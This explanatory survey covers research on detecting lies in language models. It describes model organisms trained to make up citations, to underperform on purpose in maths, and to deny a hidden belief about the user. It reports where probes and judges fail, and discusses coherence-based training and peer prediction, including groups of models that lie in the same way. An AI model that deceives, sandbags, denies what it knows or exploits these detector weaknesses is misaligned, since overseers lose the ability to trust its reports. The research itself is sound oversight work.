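When a model lies on request, a detector may be reacting to the request rather than to the lie. Researchers therefore also build model organisms, models trained to have a known fault. *Did you lie?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 13 of them, built from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both write out their reasoning before they answer. One kind invents academic citations when answering questions about AI safety. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, and a third believes that the user is a woman and adapts its answers accordingly. All of them deny the behaviour when asked.

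To make each organism, the researchers first wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. Another model wrote about 2,000 questions, some meant to trigger the behaviour and others meant only to come close. The original Qwen model answered them with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then trained the model on these transcripts without the system prompt, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

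### Checking what the organism believes

A model trained to say that the sky is green isn't necessarily lying. It may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to repeat it automatically. *Did you lie?* surveys seven families of existing model organisms and finds little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they deny. Many were built from Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. When the researchers asked the ordinary version 40 questions about whether it makes up citations on purpose, it falsely claimed to do so eight times.

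In one of two checks on their own organisms, the researchers kept only lies for which the model had stated its belief in its written reasoning. When asked about the user's gender, for example, one organism reasoned that it knew the user was female and should deny it, then told the user that it had no information. But the organisms had learned from transcripts containing this kind of reasoning, so they could have been reciting it.

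The second check therefore used new tasks in which the belief mattered but the question didn't mention it. For example, when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, the organism wrote "je suis allée", the feminine form. Organisms built from Qwen 3.5 assumed the trained gender 60% of the time, and those built from Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time. An older organism, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Even a perfect organism wouldn't reach 100%, because a model can often answer such questions without using gender.

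*Did you lie?* acknowledges that the checks are partly circular. Showing that a model believes what it denies is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only verify model organisms whose lies at least one method can already expose. The test would therefore exclude a model that hid its belief in every setting, including in its reasoning.

### Four detectors

*Did you lie?* tests four detectors. In one, GPT-5.5 Pro reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning but not the system prompt, and judges whether the model lied. Another is the method of asking unrelated questions. The other two are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. At any one layer of the model, that activity is a list of several thousand numbers, $h$. A typical probe calculates

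$$P(\text{lie}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where it has learned the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from examples of lies and honest statements. The Apollo probe reads the activity during the suspect statement. The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied and reads the activity at the point where it answers yes or no.

The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that the detector flags and the share of honest answers that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

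| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the organisms, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models. But the researchers had kept only lies that were evident from the organisms' reasoning, which the judge could read. The judge would probably do worse on a model whose reasoning didn't reveal its lies.

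The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on the organisms, which means it usually rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer. Its balanced accuracy was still close to guessing because that score also depends on the cutoff for calling an answer a lie, which the researchers had set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary answers. A probe that cleared 99% of the honest answers but caught only 5% of the lies would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52. A lower cutoff might work better, but the evaluator would need known lies from the suspect model to choose one. Cutoffs can also distort published results. When the researchers reproduced the original Apollo study and corrected how it had set the cutoff, the share of lies caught in one test fell from 96% to 73%.

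To test whether training had caused the drops, they gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt about the user's gender instead of training it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored about 0.5, so both fail on this kind of lie even when it comes from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training makes the lie harder for that probe to detect.

Asking unrelated questions has had mixed results since 2023. It works well on prompted lies by much newer models, scoring 0.94 on Gemma 4 31B, but it did no better than guessing on the organisms.

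### Do stronger models hide lies better?

When models lied on instruction, all four detectors tended to do better on the more capable ones, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 across 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

Part of the judge's improvement probably comes from reading reasoning that mentions the lie. Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same score on the capability index the researchers used, but the judge scored 0.85 on Qwen, which writes out its reasoning and often mentions the lie there, and 0.53 on Llama, which doesn't write out its reasoning. The researchers never told the models to hide a lie from someone reading their reasoning.

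The trend may not hold for models trained to lie. All 13 organisms come from two similar models of the same size, so they can't show how detection changes with scale.

### Which lies the probes miss

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) sorts lies by what they are about and why the model tells them. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all generated by the four models being tested. Like MASK, the benchmark defines a model's belief as what the model consistently asserts when not pressured to lie.

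The last column of the table gives the AUROC of the benchmark's basic probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe learned from statements the model made when instructed to be honest or dishonest.

| Dataset | What the lie is about | Reason for lying | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model itself, such as whether it is human | The prompt encourages it | 1.00 |
| Instructed Deception | Facts about the world | The prompt encourages it | 0.95 |
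| Insider Trading | The model itself | The prompt encourages it | 0.93 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | Training | 0.45 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Facts about the world | The truth could help someone do harm | 0.41 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows a hazardous fact | The truth could help someone do harm | 0.12 |

The seventh dataset, Soft Trigger, comes from organisms trained to answer falsely when a certain kind of phrase appears in the prompt.

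The probe works when the prompt encourages the lie, as in the probe's training data, and fails when the lie comes from the model's training. In the bottom row, it rated honest answers as more suspicious than lies nearly nine times out of ten. Reversing its ratings would correct that row but make the probe fail on the first three.

More elaborate probes don't solve the problem. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested six kinds on Mistral's answers, each at two depths in the model. On the knowledge report dataset, none had an AUROC above 0.42. A probe trained on half of that dataset and tested on the other half scored about 0.95, so the lies and the honest answers differ in some way a probe can learn, though that difference might not be dishonesty.

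Some of the labels are also doubtful. The multiple-choice test in Harm-Pressure Choice counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model gets the question right in harmless contexts. *Did you lie?* had another model recheck the answer key for Llama's samples, and that model disagreed with the key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. Where the key is wrong, the answer labelled a lie may be correct. But random labelling errors would pull a detector's AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain scores well below 0.5.

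### When a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence

In the knowledge report, the model sees a hazardous question and has to say only whether it knows the answer. "I do not know the answer" is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it does. Al Zami and colleagues found 78 lies by Llama and 112 honest answers that consisted of exactly this sentence.

No test for contradictions within a conversation can separate them, because each conversation contains only one short, self-consistent statement. A judge reading the transcript can't separate them either. The contradiction appears only when the evaluator asks the hazardous question in another conversation and the model answers it correctly.

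These denials also explain how a probe can score well without detecting lies. Of Llama's 139 lies in the dataset, 125 deny knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. For a detector that gives only a yes or a no, the AUROC depends on the shares of lies and honest answers that it flags. A rule that flagged every denial would get

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{125}{139} - \tfrac{135}{2000}\right) \approx 0.92.$$

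The benchmark's probe trained on this dataset scores 0.97 on Llama, and wording could account for most of that score. One of Al Zami and colleagues' own detectors had this fault. It was built from role-played characters who feign or admit ignorance, and it caught 88% of the lies but also flagged 95% of the honest denials.

They then tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it knew an answer. They gave Llama 60 questions that it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded private details of real places. After each question, they wrote the same denials of knowledge into Llama's reply. The average activity after the known questions, minus the average after the unknowable ones, gives a direction. The further a new denial's activity lies along this direction, the more likely the model is to know the answer. They did the same for three other models, and tested whether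 the direction could separate lies from honest denials with the same wording.

| Model | AUROC | What a lucky random direction would score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.59 | 0.62 |

(Random directions beat the figure in the last column only 2.5% of the time. For Gemma there were just 34 lies, and only the opening sentence was the same.)

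The results for Mistral and Llama are encouraging, but the lies and the honest denials were responses to different questions, so the direction may reflect that difference rather than lying. The direction also did poorly on the models trained to keep the user's gender secret. It scored 0.86 on the Llama version, barely above the 0.82 that a random direction could reach by luck, and 0.44 on the Mistral version.

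### Probes and role-play

It is debatable whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it makes false statements, just as it is in MASK's role-play scenarios. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts the statements as lies if they contradict what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, because the user gets the same false content either way. The results show what the probes respond to, whichever view is right.

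Von Klinski and colleagues gave three models 15 personas that reject established facts, including a conspiracy theorist and a medieval physician. For each question they collected one answer from the persona and one from the ordinary assistant, 8,916 responses in all, and ran existing probes on them. At first each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it. Most of the probes did well, but a probe could succeed just by detecting the persona in the prompt. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same persona prompt and ran the probes again.

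Another test checks whether the probes confuse lying with disobedience. In one example, the model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The reply is either "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Brackets test |
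|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Trained on role-played deception | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Trained on DolusChat, a large set of paired honest and dishonest replies | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes did worse than guessing when both answers followed the same prompt. Nearly all the older probes failed the brackets test, rating the correct answer as more suspicious. The one that passed gave reversed verdicts on the ordinary persona test.

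The new probe's perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because its training examples include questions where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly, which makes the true answer the disobedient one. Its 0.98 on the personas is better evidence, and it stayed above 0.90 on the other two models. The new probe may still depend on some other accidental pattern. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the brackets test and two similar ones, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt, so at least one cause of failure remains unidentified.

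### What carries over to a model that learned to lie on its own

The model organisms in *Did you lie?* learned to lie from transcripts generated with a system prompt, so their lies may still resemble prompted ones. A model that discovered during training that lying earned rewards might represent its lies quite differently. Nobody trained the organisms to evade lie detectors either. A developer could do this by accident by rewarding a model for passing one.

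Real liars could arguably be easier to catch. A model may need to keep track of a hidden goal to pursue it across many conversations without giving itself away, and a belief it uses that often might leave a clearer trace than one instilled with 2,000 questions. No one has a confirmed example of such a model to test this on.

Lie detectors don't transfer reliably even between models known to lie. Al Zami and colleagues compared their main detector's scores with the published results of Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition with model organisms and prompted liars that they hadn't used in development. The detector's mean AUROC was 0.91 on Llama's Liars' Bench datasets but 0.66 on the eight competition datasets it could be run on, which would have placed it 16th of 30. More access to the model doesn't reliably fix this. In Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute.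 But How Much?*, seeing one hidden layer gave most of the benefit for detecting lies, and seeing more layers didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

Even a detector with a good score raises many false alarms when lies are rare. On GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models in *Did you lie?*, the best detector other than the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on prompted lies. Suppose it catches 91% of lies and clears 91% of honest answers, and that 100 of a model's 10,000 statements are lies. It will flag 91 lies and 891 honest statements, so about 9% of its warnings will be right. An investigator could use these warnings to decide where to look, but a warning is far too weak to establish that a particular statement is a lie.

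An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding what it knows about the untested drug could start with drugs whose trial results are public. She could confirm that the model knows those results, train a copy to deny them, and run the detector on the copy. If the detector misses the copy's lies, its failure to flag the original model is very weak evidence that the original is honest. If it catches them, she has a reason to use it on the original, though the original may have learned to lie in a way that her training didn't reproduce.

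## When coherence replaces the answer key

Developers can use consistency to train a model as well as to evaluate it. If nobody knows the right answers to a set of questions, developers can search for the answers that are most consistent with each other and train the model to give those. Training is a harder test of coherence as a guide to truth than evaluation is, because the search may find answers that are coherent but false.

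### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on a model's internal activity without any right answers. The software presents each claim twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". From the model's activity, the probe calculates a probability that each version is true, $p^+$ and $p^-$. Training makes the average of this loss as small as possible:

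$$\left(p^+ - (1-p^-)\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The squared difference on the left is a negation check. The other term penalises a probe that passes this check by assigning 0.5 to everything. Such a probe has a loss of 0.25, while one that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 to a statement and its negation has a loss of 0.01.

A probe that detects truth would have a low loss, but so would many others. In a 2023 reply recounted in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), Sebastian Farquhar and others showed that CCS can sort statements by whether they agree with a character in the prompt. If the character thinks the claim is true, "Yes" agrees with him and "No" doesn't, so a probe for agreement satisfies the consistency constraint just as well.

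CCS also can't distinguish truth from its reverse. A probe that gives 0.1 to every true statement and 0.9 to every false one has the same loss as a probe that does the opposite. This is a simple case of the isolation objection. Researchers need some right answers to choose between the two probes.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a requirement that each label should be predictable from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. Given claims $x_i$, it looks for the labels $y_i$ (true or false) that maximise

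$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}) - I .$$

Here $P$ is the model's probability for a label given the other labeled claims as examples, $I$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $P$ and $I$. The table adapts an example from the paper.

| Claim | Labelling A | Labelling B | Labelling C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | True | False |
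| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | False | True |
| Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code | False | True | True |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests | True | False | False |

None of the labellings contains a contradiction. C follows no single idea, so its labels are hard to predict from one another. B follows a single idea but reverses the meaning of "harmless". The model has already learned what the word means from human writing, so it assigns B a lower probability than A. This lets ICM rule out a kind of reversal that CCS can't.

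Trying every labelling is impossible for thousands of claims, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks a claim and gives it the label the model finds most likely, given the others.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. It keeps the result if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has fallen by an amount $d$, it keeps the result with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
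5. It returns to step 2.

At the first step, the search has a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5. After 100 steps, that chance is about 6%. Keeping some of these changes early on helps the search recover from a poor start, and so does relabeling old claims. When all the starting labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent on new examples, with CCS probes for comparison.

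| Task | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem right? (GSM8K) | 78.1 (benchmark) | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (benchmark) | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 (benchmark) | 77.0 | 79.7 | Not reported |

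ICM came within about a point of the answer key on three tasks and beat ordinary human labels on the fourth. On the blog posts, the human annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test examples.

Models trained on ICM's labels also did better than models trained on equally accurate labels with randomly placed errors. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, self-consistent errors are likely to survive training, because the labels would repeat them.

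ICM also supplied the labels for a reward model, which scored responses during the training of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But another Anthropic reward model scored this comparison, and some of the responses it scored highly may have been false. When the researchers tested the two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average.

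ICM fails when the intended idea isn't salient, meaning the model doesn't readily connect it with the task. In one test, the poem labeled "better" was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which of two poems was better. ICM was no more accurate than random guessing. It couldn't have been expected to find such a private preference, but a developer without an answer key wouldn't have known that it had failed.

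The contradiction count matters too. Without it, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label, which is easy to predict and useless.

### Why coherence might improve accuracy

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, January 2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole set, conditioning each answer on the earlier ones. ICM's score is similar but conditions each answer on all the others.

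The most coherent set of answers doesn't always contain the most likely answer to each question. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% use it on neither, but half of them put mustard on burgers and half put ketchup on fries. If these two habits are independent within that group, 17.5% of all people have both. Mustard is more common than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair.

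Coherence can help by acting as regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions that stops a learner from fitting a few examples too closely. Suppose an evaluator checks $N$ answers drawn at random from a large set. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability $1-\delta$, the accuracy on the checked answers differs from the accuracy on the whole set by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

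where $\chi$ is the coherence in bits, which is never above zero. With 1,000 checked answers and a probability of 95%, the limit is 32 percentage points for a set with a coherence of −100. For a coherence of −1,000 it is 100 points, which tells the evaluator nothing. In this theorem, coherence helps to extend what we learn from an anchor to unchecked answers, but it doesn't replace the anchor.

The result also depends on the model's prior, the probabilities it assigns before learning from the task. The guarantee is strongest when the prior is closest to the process that generates the right answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best practical choice because it has learned from so much data. However, if the model assigns a popular misconception a higher probability than the truth, a search for coherence will tend to pick the misconception.

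They acknowledge that their theorem shows only that their form of regularisation maximises a lower limit on accuracy in the worst cases. Another form might do better in practice, and they haven't compared them. The theorem also assumes some labelled answers. For training on coherence alone, the most interesting case, where nobody has an answer key, they offer a conjecture with an informal argument but no proof.

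Their experiments are preliminary. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics problems, using its other answers as examples. Average accuracy across 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but a developer would need the correct answers to identify that round.

### Patterns that are easier to find than truth

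Canavan and colleagues built datasets to find out when such methods fail. They tested CCS, a similar probe based on principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions in which the model's activity varies most), and several other methods. They also tested a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, in which the model labels some examples, uses those labels as worked examples for the next round, and repeats. Earlier work had found that the substitute's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

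One set of experiments added a pattern unrelated to truth. Each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the added pattern was extra punctuation, and within 2 when it was a change of tense. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient pattern to the model.

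Explicitly asking for the truth often didn't help. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave labels that matched the speaker's political side better than the facts. With online comments, every method except the ICM substitute tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. A method like these might sort claims about the untested drug by whether they sound like the manufacturer's publicity, and those labels could be perfectly coherent.

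Unbalanced data caused a different problem. In one test, the methods had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them had an AUROC above 0.75. Imbalance wasn't always harmful, though. CCS and PCA got worse when every mathematics solution in training was right, but did as well as before, or better, when every solution was wrong. This is surprising for CCS, which subtracts the average activity for "Yes" and for "No". If every "Yes" is false, the subtraction should remove information about truth too.

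The last challenge was to recognise questions with no right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would score right solutions high, wrong ones low and opinions in between. They measured this by

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\text{Var}(\text{mathematics scores})}{\text{Var}(\text{all scores})},$$

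with equal weight on the two kinds of claim. The result is 50% if the scores for opinions are distributed exactly like those for mathematics, and close to 100% if every opinion gets the same middling score. None of the methods reached 60%. If both kinds had the same average score, a value of 60% would mean that the scores for opinions were still spread 82% as widely as those for mathematics. Some of these methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, so a test on checkable questions alone would have missed the problem.

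Ensembles, which combine 128 or 256 probes, helped in some cases. One version reverses any probe that disagrees with the rest on at least half of the examples, then adds up the scores. This works if most of the probes detect truth at least weakly, but if most detect politics, the ensemble will too. Ensembles of PCA probes overcame the political pattern, but no ensemble overcame toxicity or solved overconfidence.

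### Training on easy questions

Another approach is to train on easy questions with known answers and hope that what is learned also works on hard ones. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple claims that one number is larger than another, then used it on the harder tasks.

On the malicious commands, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, better than any method that learned from the unbalanced data. With Llama 3.1 8B its AUROC was only 0.67, although CCS had shown that at least 0.75 was possible with balanced data. Politics and toxicity also misled the probe, and it was overconfident about opinions. Without some labelled commands, a developer who had only the 8B model could not have known that the easy questions were a poor guide to the commands.

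The researchers also combined the two approaches. One probe learned from both the easy labels and the CCS loss. Some ensembles gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on those questions got about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. These combinations sometimes did better than either approach alone, but none did so reliably.

Some of the datasets are artificial, and the tests did not include fine-tuning, which ICM used in its main experiments. A fine-tuned model might do better. Still, these methods failed on fairly simple patterns, and the coherence of their answers did not reveal the failures.

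### Peer prediction

A model can also earn rewards for answers that help to predict what other models say. Economists developed this idea, called peer prediction, to get honest reports from people when nobody could check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. (Qiu is also the first author of the coherence theory.)

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$, then estimates it again after reading a second participant's answer $A_s$. The second participant's reward is

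$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

If reading $A_s$ raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the reward is 0.69, and if it lowers the probability to 0.15, the reward is −0.69. Every participant takes both roles, and its score is the total over all pairings and experts. The idea is that a well-informed model can help predict both other good answers and common mistakes, as a good student can often guess where classmates will go wrong.

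The main theorem shows that honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. It also shows that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. To see what this does and doesn't rule out, suppose two models each form an opinion, yes or no, with equal chances, and their opinions match 80% of the time. The expert knows these probabilities and, in the last two rows, also knows what the models are doing.

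| What the models do | Average reward for the first model |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.19 |
| The first always says yes, the second is honest | −0.22 |
| The first reverses its opinion, the second is honest | −0.64 |
| Both always say yes | 0 |
| Both reverse their opinions | 0.19 |

If the second model is honest, the first does best by being honest too. But the last two rows are also equilibria. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026), a draft paper on using language models for economic theory, objects that uninformative equilibria in the original 2005 version of peer prediction can score at least as well as honesty. In the newer version, saying yes every time scores lower than honesty. Reversing every opinion scores the same, though, so the theorem doesn't exclude a group of models that all lie in the same way. A real expert might break this tie in favor of honesty because, like the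 model in ICM, it has already learned what the words usually mean.

The theorem also assumes a shared prior: all the models start with the same view of how likely each combination of answers is, which won't be true of models trained on different data. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker result, that nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying when the pools of participants and experts are large and drawn from the same population. The more the priors disagree, the larger the pools must be.

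Even when these conditions hold, the theorem is about honesty and not accuracy, so models that share a mistaken belief can all earn good rewards by reporting it.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters and no special training. It also worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four participants that produced the training answers were honest.

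The method can depend heavily on the share of honest participants. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. The method worked better with a smaller expert, and it also worked in a separate test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families. The theorem doesn't cover models that coordinate their lies.

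Qiu and colleagues also report that the method resists deception better when the participants are much larger than the expert. They argue that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends more on what it reads, which makes misleading information costlier. The detailed results are less tidy. When honest and deceptive versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters competed, the honest one scored higher on the following shares of questions:

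| Expert | Honest version scores higher |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 77% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% |

How well average scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Their correlation was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The researchers recommend choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers. That is sensible, but it means the method still needs an answer key in practice.

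*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) proposes using repeated runs of one model in place of peers. The score compares answers to the same question with answers to other questions, to measure how much an answer reveals about which question the model received. A model that gave a different wrong answer to each question, and repeated it every time, would therefore get the highest possible score.

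### What this training does to later checks

Suppose a model is right on 60% of questions. It passes a consistency check on 90% of the questions it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, so an answer that passes has an 82% chance of being right. A developer then trains the model for consistency. Its accuracy rises to 70%, but it now passes on 98% of the questions it gets right and 90% of those it gets wrong. The check has become nearly useless, because an answer that passes has a 72% chance of being right, barely above the model's overall accuracy.

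These numbers are invented, and the general claim that training for consistency makes later consistency checks less informative is an inference. None of the experiments described here measured how well a consistency check detected errors before and after such training. The check would keep its value if the training mainly corrected wrong answers and the remaining errors stayed inconsistent.

Some indirect evidence supports the inference. In early runs of the mathematics experiment in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, the model's answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern. The researchers suspected that the process was moving towards answers with high coherence and low accuracy. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original state, without the accumulated examples. Paleka and colleagues' adjusted forecasts are more relevant, since they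 became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment but not reliably more accurate.

Researchers could test this directly by measuring a consistency check's AUROC on a set of anchor questions, training the model for consistency on other questions, and then measuring the AUROC again. They should include both the kind of consistency that the training rewarded and other kinds, because improving one kind may not improve the others.

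## Combining both checks in one claim

A consistency check is useful if the answers that pass it are right more often than the answers that fail it. An evaluator can measure the difference in accuracy by directly checking a small sample from each group. She has to measure it again whenever the developer retrains the model, because training for consistency could shrink it.

### Checking some answers from each group

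In this invented example, a model answers 10,000 questions several times each, and the evaluator takes the most common answer to each question as the model's answer. For 8,000 questions, at least 80% of the repeats agree. She can check only 400 answers, so she draws 320 at random from the high-agreement group and 80 from the rest, in proportion to the size of each group.

| Group | Answers | Checked | Right | Share right | Estimated wrong answers in the whole group |
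|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 8,000 | 320 | 288 | 90% | 800 |
| The rest | 2,000 | 80 | 36 | 45% | 1,100 |

To estimate the overall accuracy, she weights each group by its share of the answers:

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.45 = 0.81 .$$

If $a_h$ is a group's share of all the answers, $p_h$ is its accuracy in the sample and $n_h$ is the number of checks, the 95% margin of error is

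$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_h \frac{a_h^2\, p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}} = 0.034 .$$

The estimate is therefore 81%, give or take 3.4 points. If she had drawn 400 answers without regard to agreement, the margin would have been 3.8 points, and she would have needed about 507 checks to reduce it to 3.4. An ordinary sample might by chance contain 330 high-agreement answers, or 310, which would push the estimate up or down. Fixing the number from each group in advance removes this variation. If agreement turned out to be useless, with both groups 81% right, the margin would be 3.8 points with either method.

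The saving is modest. The 800 wrong answers in the top row probably matter more, because anyone who accepted every high-agreement answer would have accepted all of them. The 800 is an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 540 to 1,060.

### Prediction-powered inference

Dividing answers into two groups treats 80% agreement and 100% agreement as the same thing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use a numerical score for every answer instead. They designed the method for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and a great many cheap predictions from a machine-learning system, for example about the structures of proteins. Here the prediction $f$ can be the agreement rate, and the measurement $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ unchecked answers and $n$ checked ones, the estimated accuracy is

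$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unchecked}} f \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{checked}} (f - Y).$$

The first average treats agreement as accuracy. The second corrects for how much agreement overstates accuracy on the checked answers. Suppose agreement averages 92% on the unchecked answers and 94% on the 400 checked answers, of which 83% are right. Agreement overstates accuracy by 11 points, so the estimate is 92 − 11 = 81%. The 83% from the checked answers alone is a little too high because that sample happened to contain more high-agreement answers than usual.

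The scores can be badly biased without spoiling the estimate, because the same bias appears in both averages and cancels out. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance. When there are many unchecked answers, the term with $N$ almost disappears. What matters then is how closely the score follows right and wrong from one answer to the next.

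If it follows them poorly, the correction adds more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) acknowledges this weakness in the original method and adapts the correction to the quality of the predictions. The usual way to do so is to multiply the scores by a weight $\lambda$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight. With many unchecked answers, its variance is

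$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2 - 2\lambda\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the score and being right. This is smallest when $\lambda = \rho\,\sigma_Y/\sigma_f$, and it then equals $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)/n$. Checked answers alone would give $\sigma_Y^2/n$, so the best weighting reduces the variance by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, and the number of checks needed falls in the same proportion.

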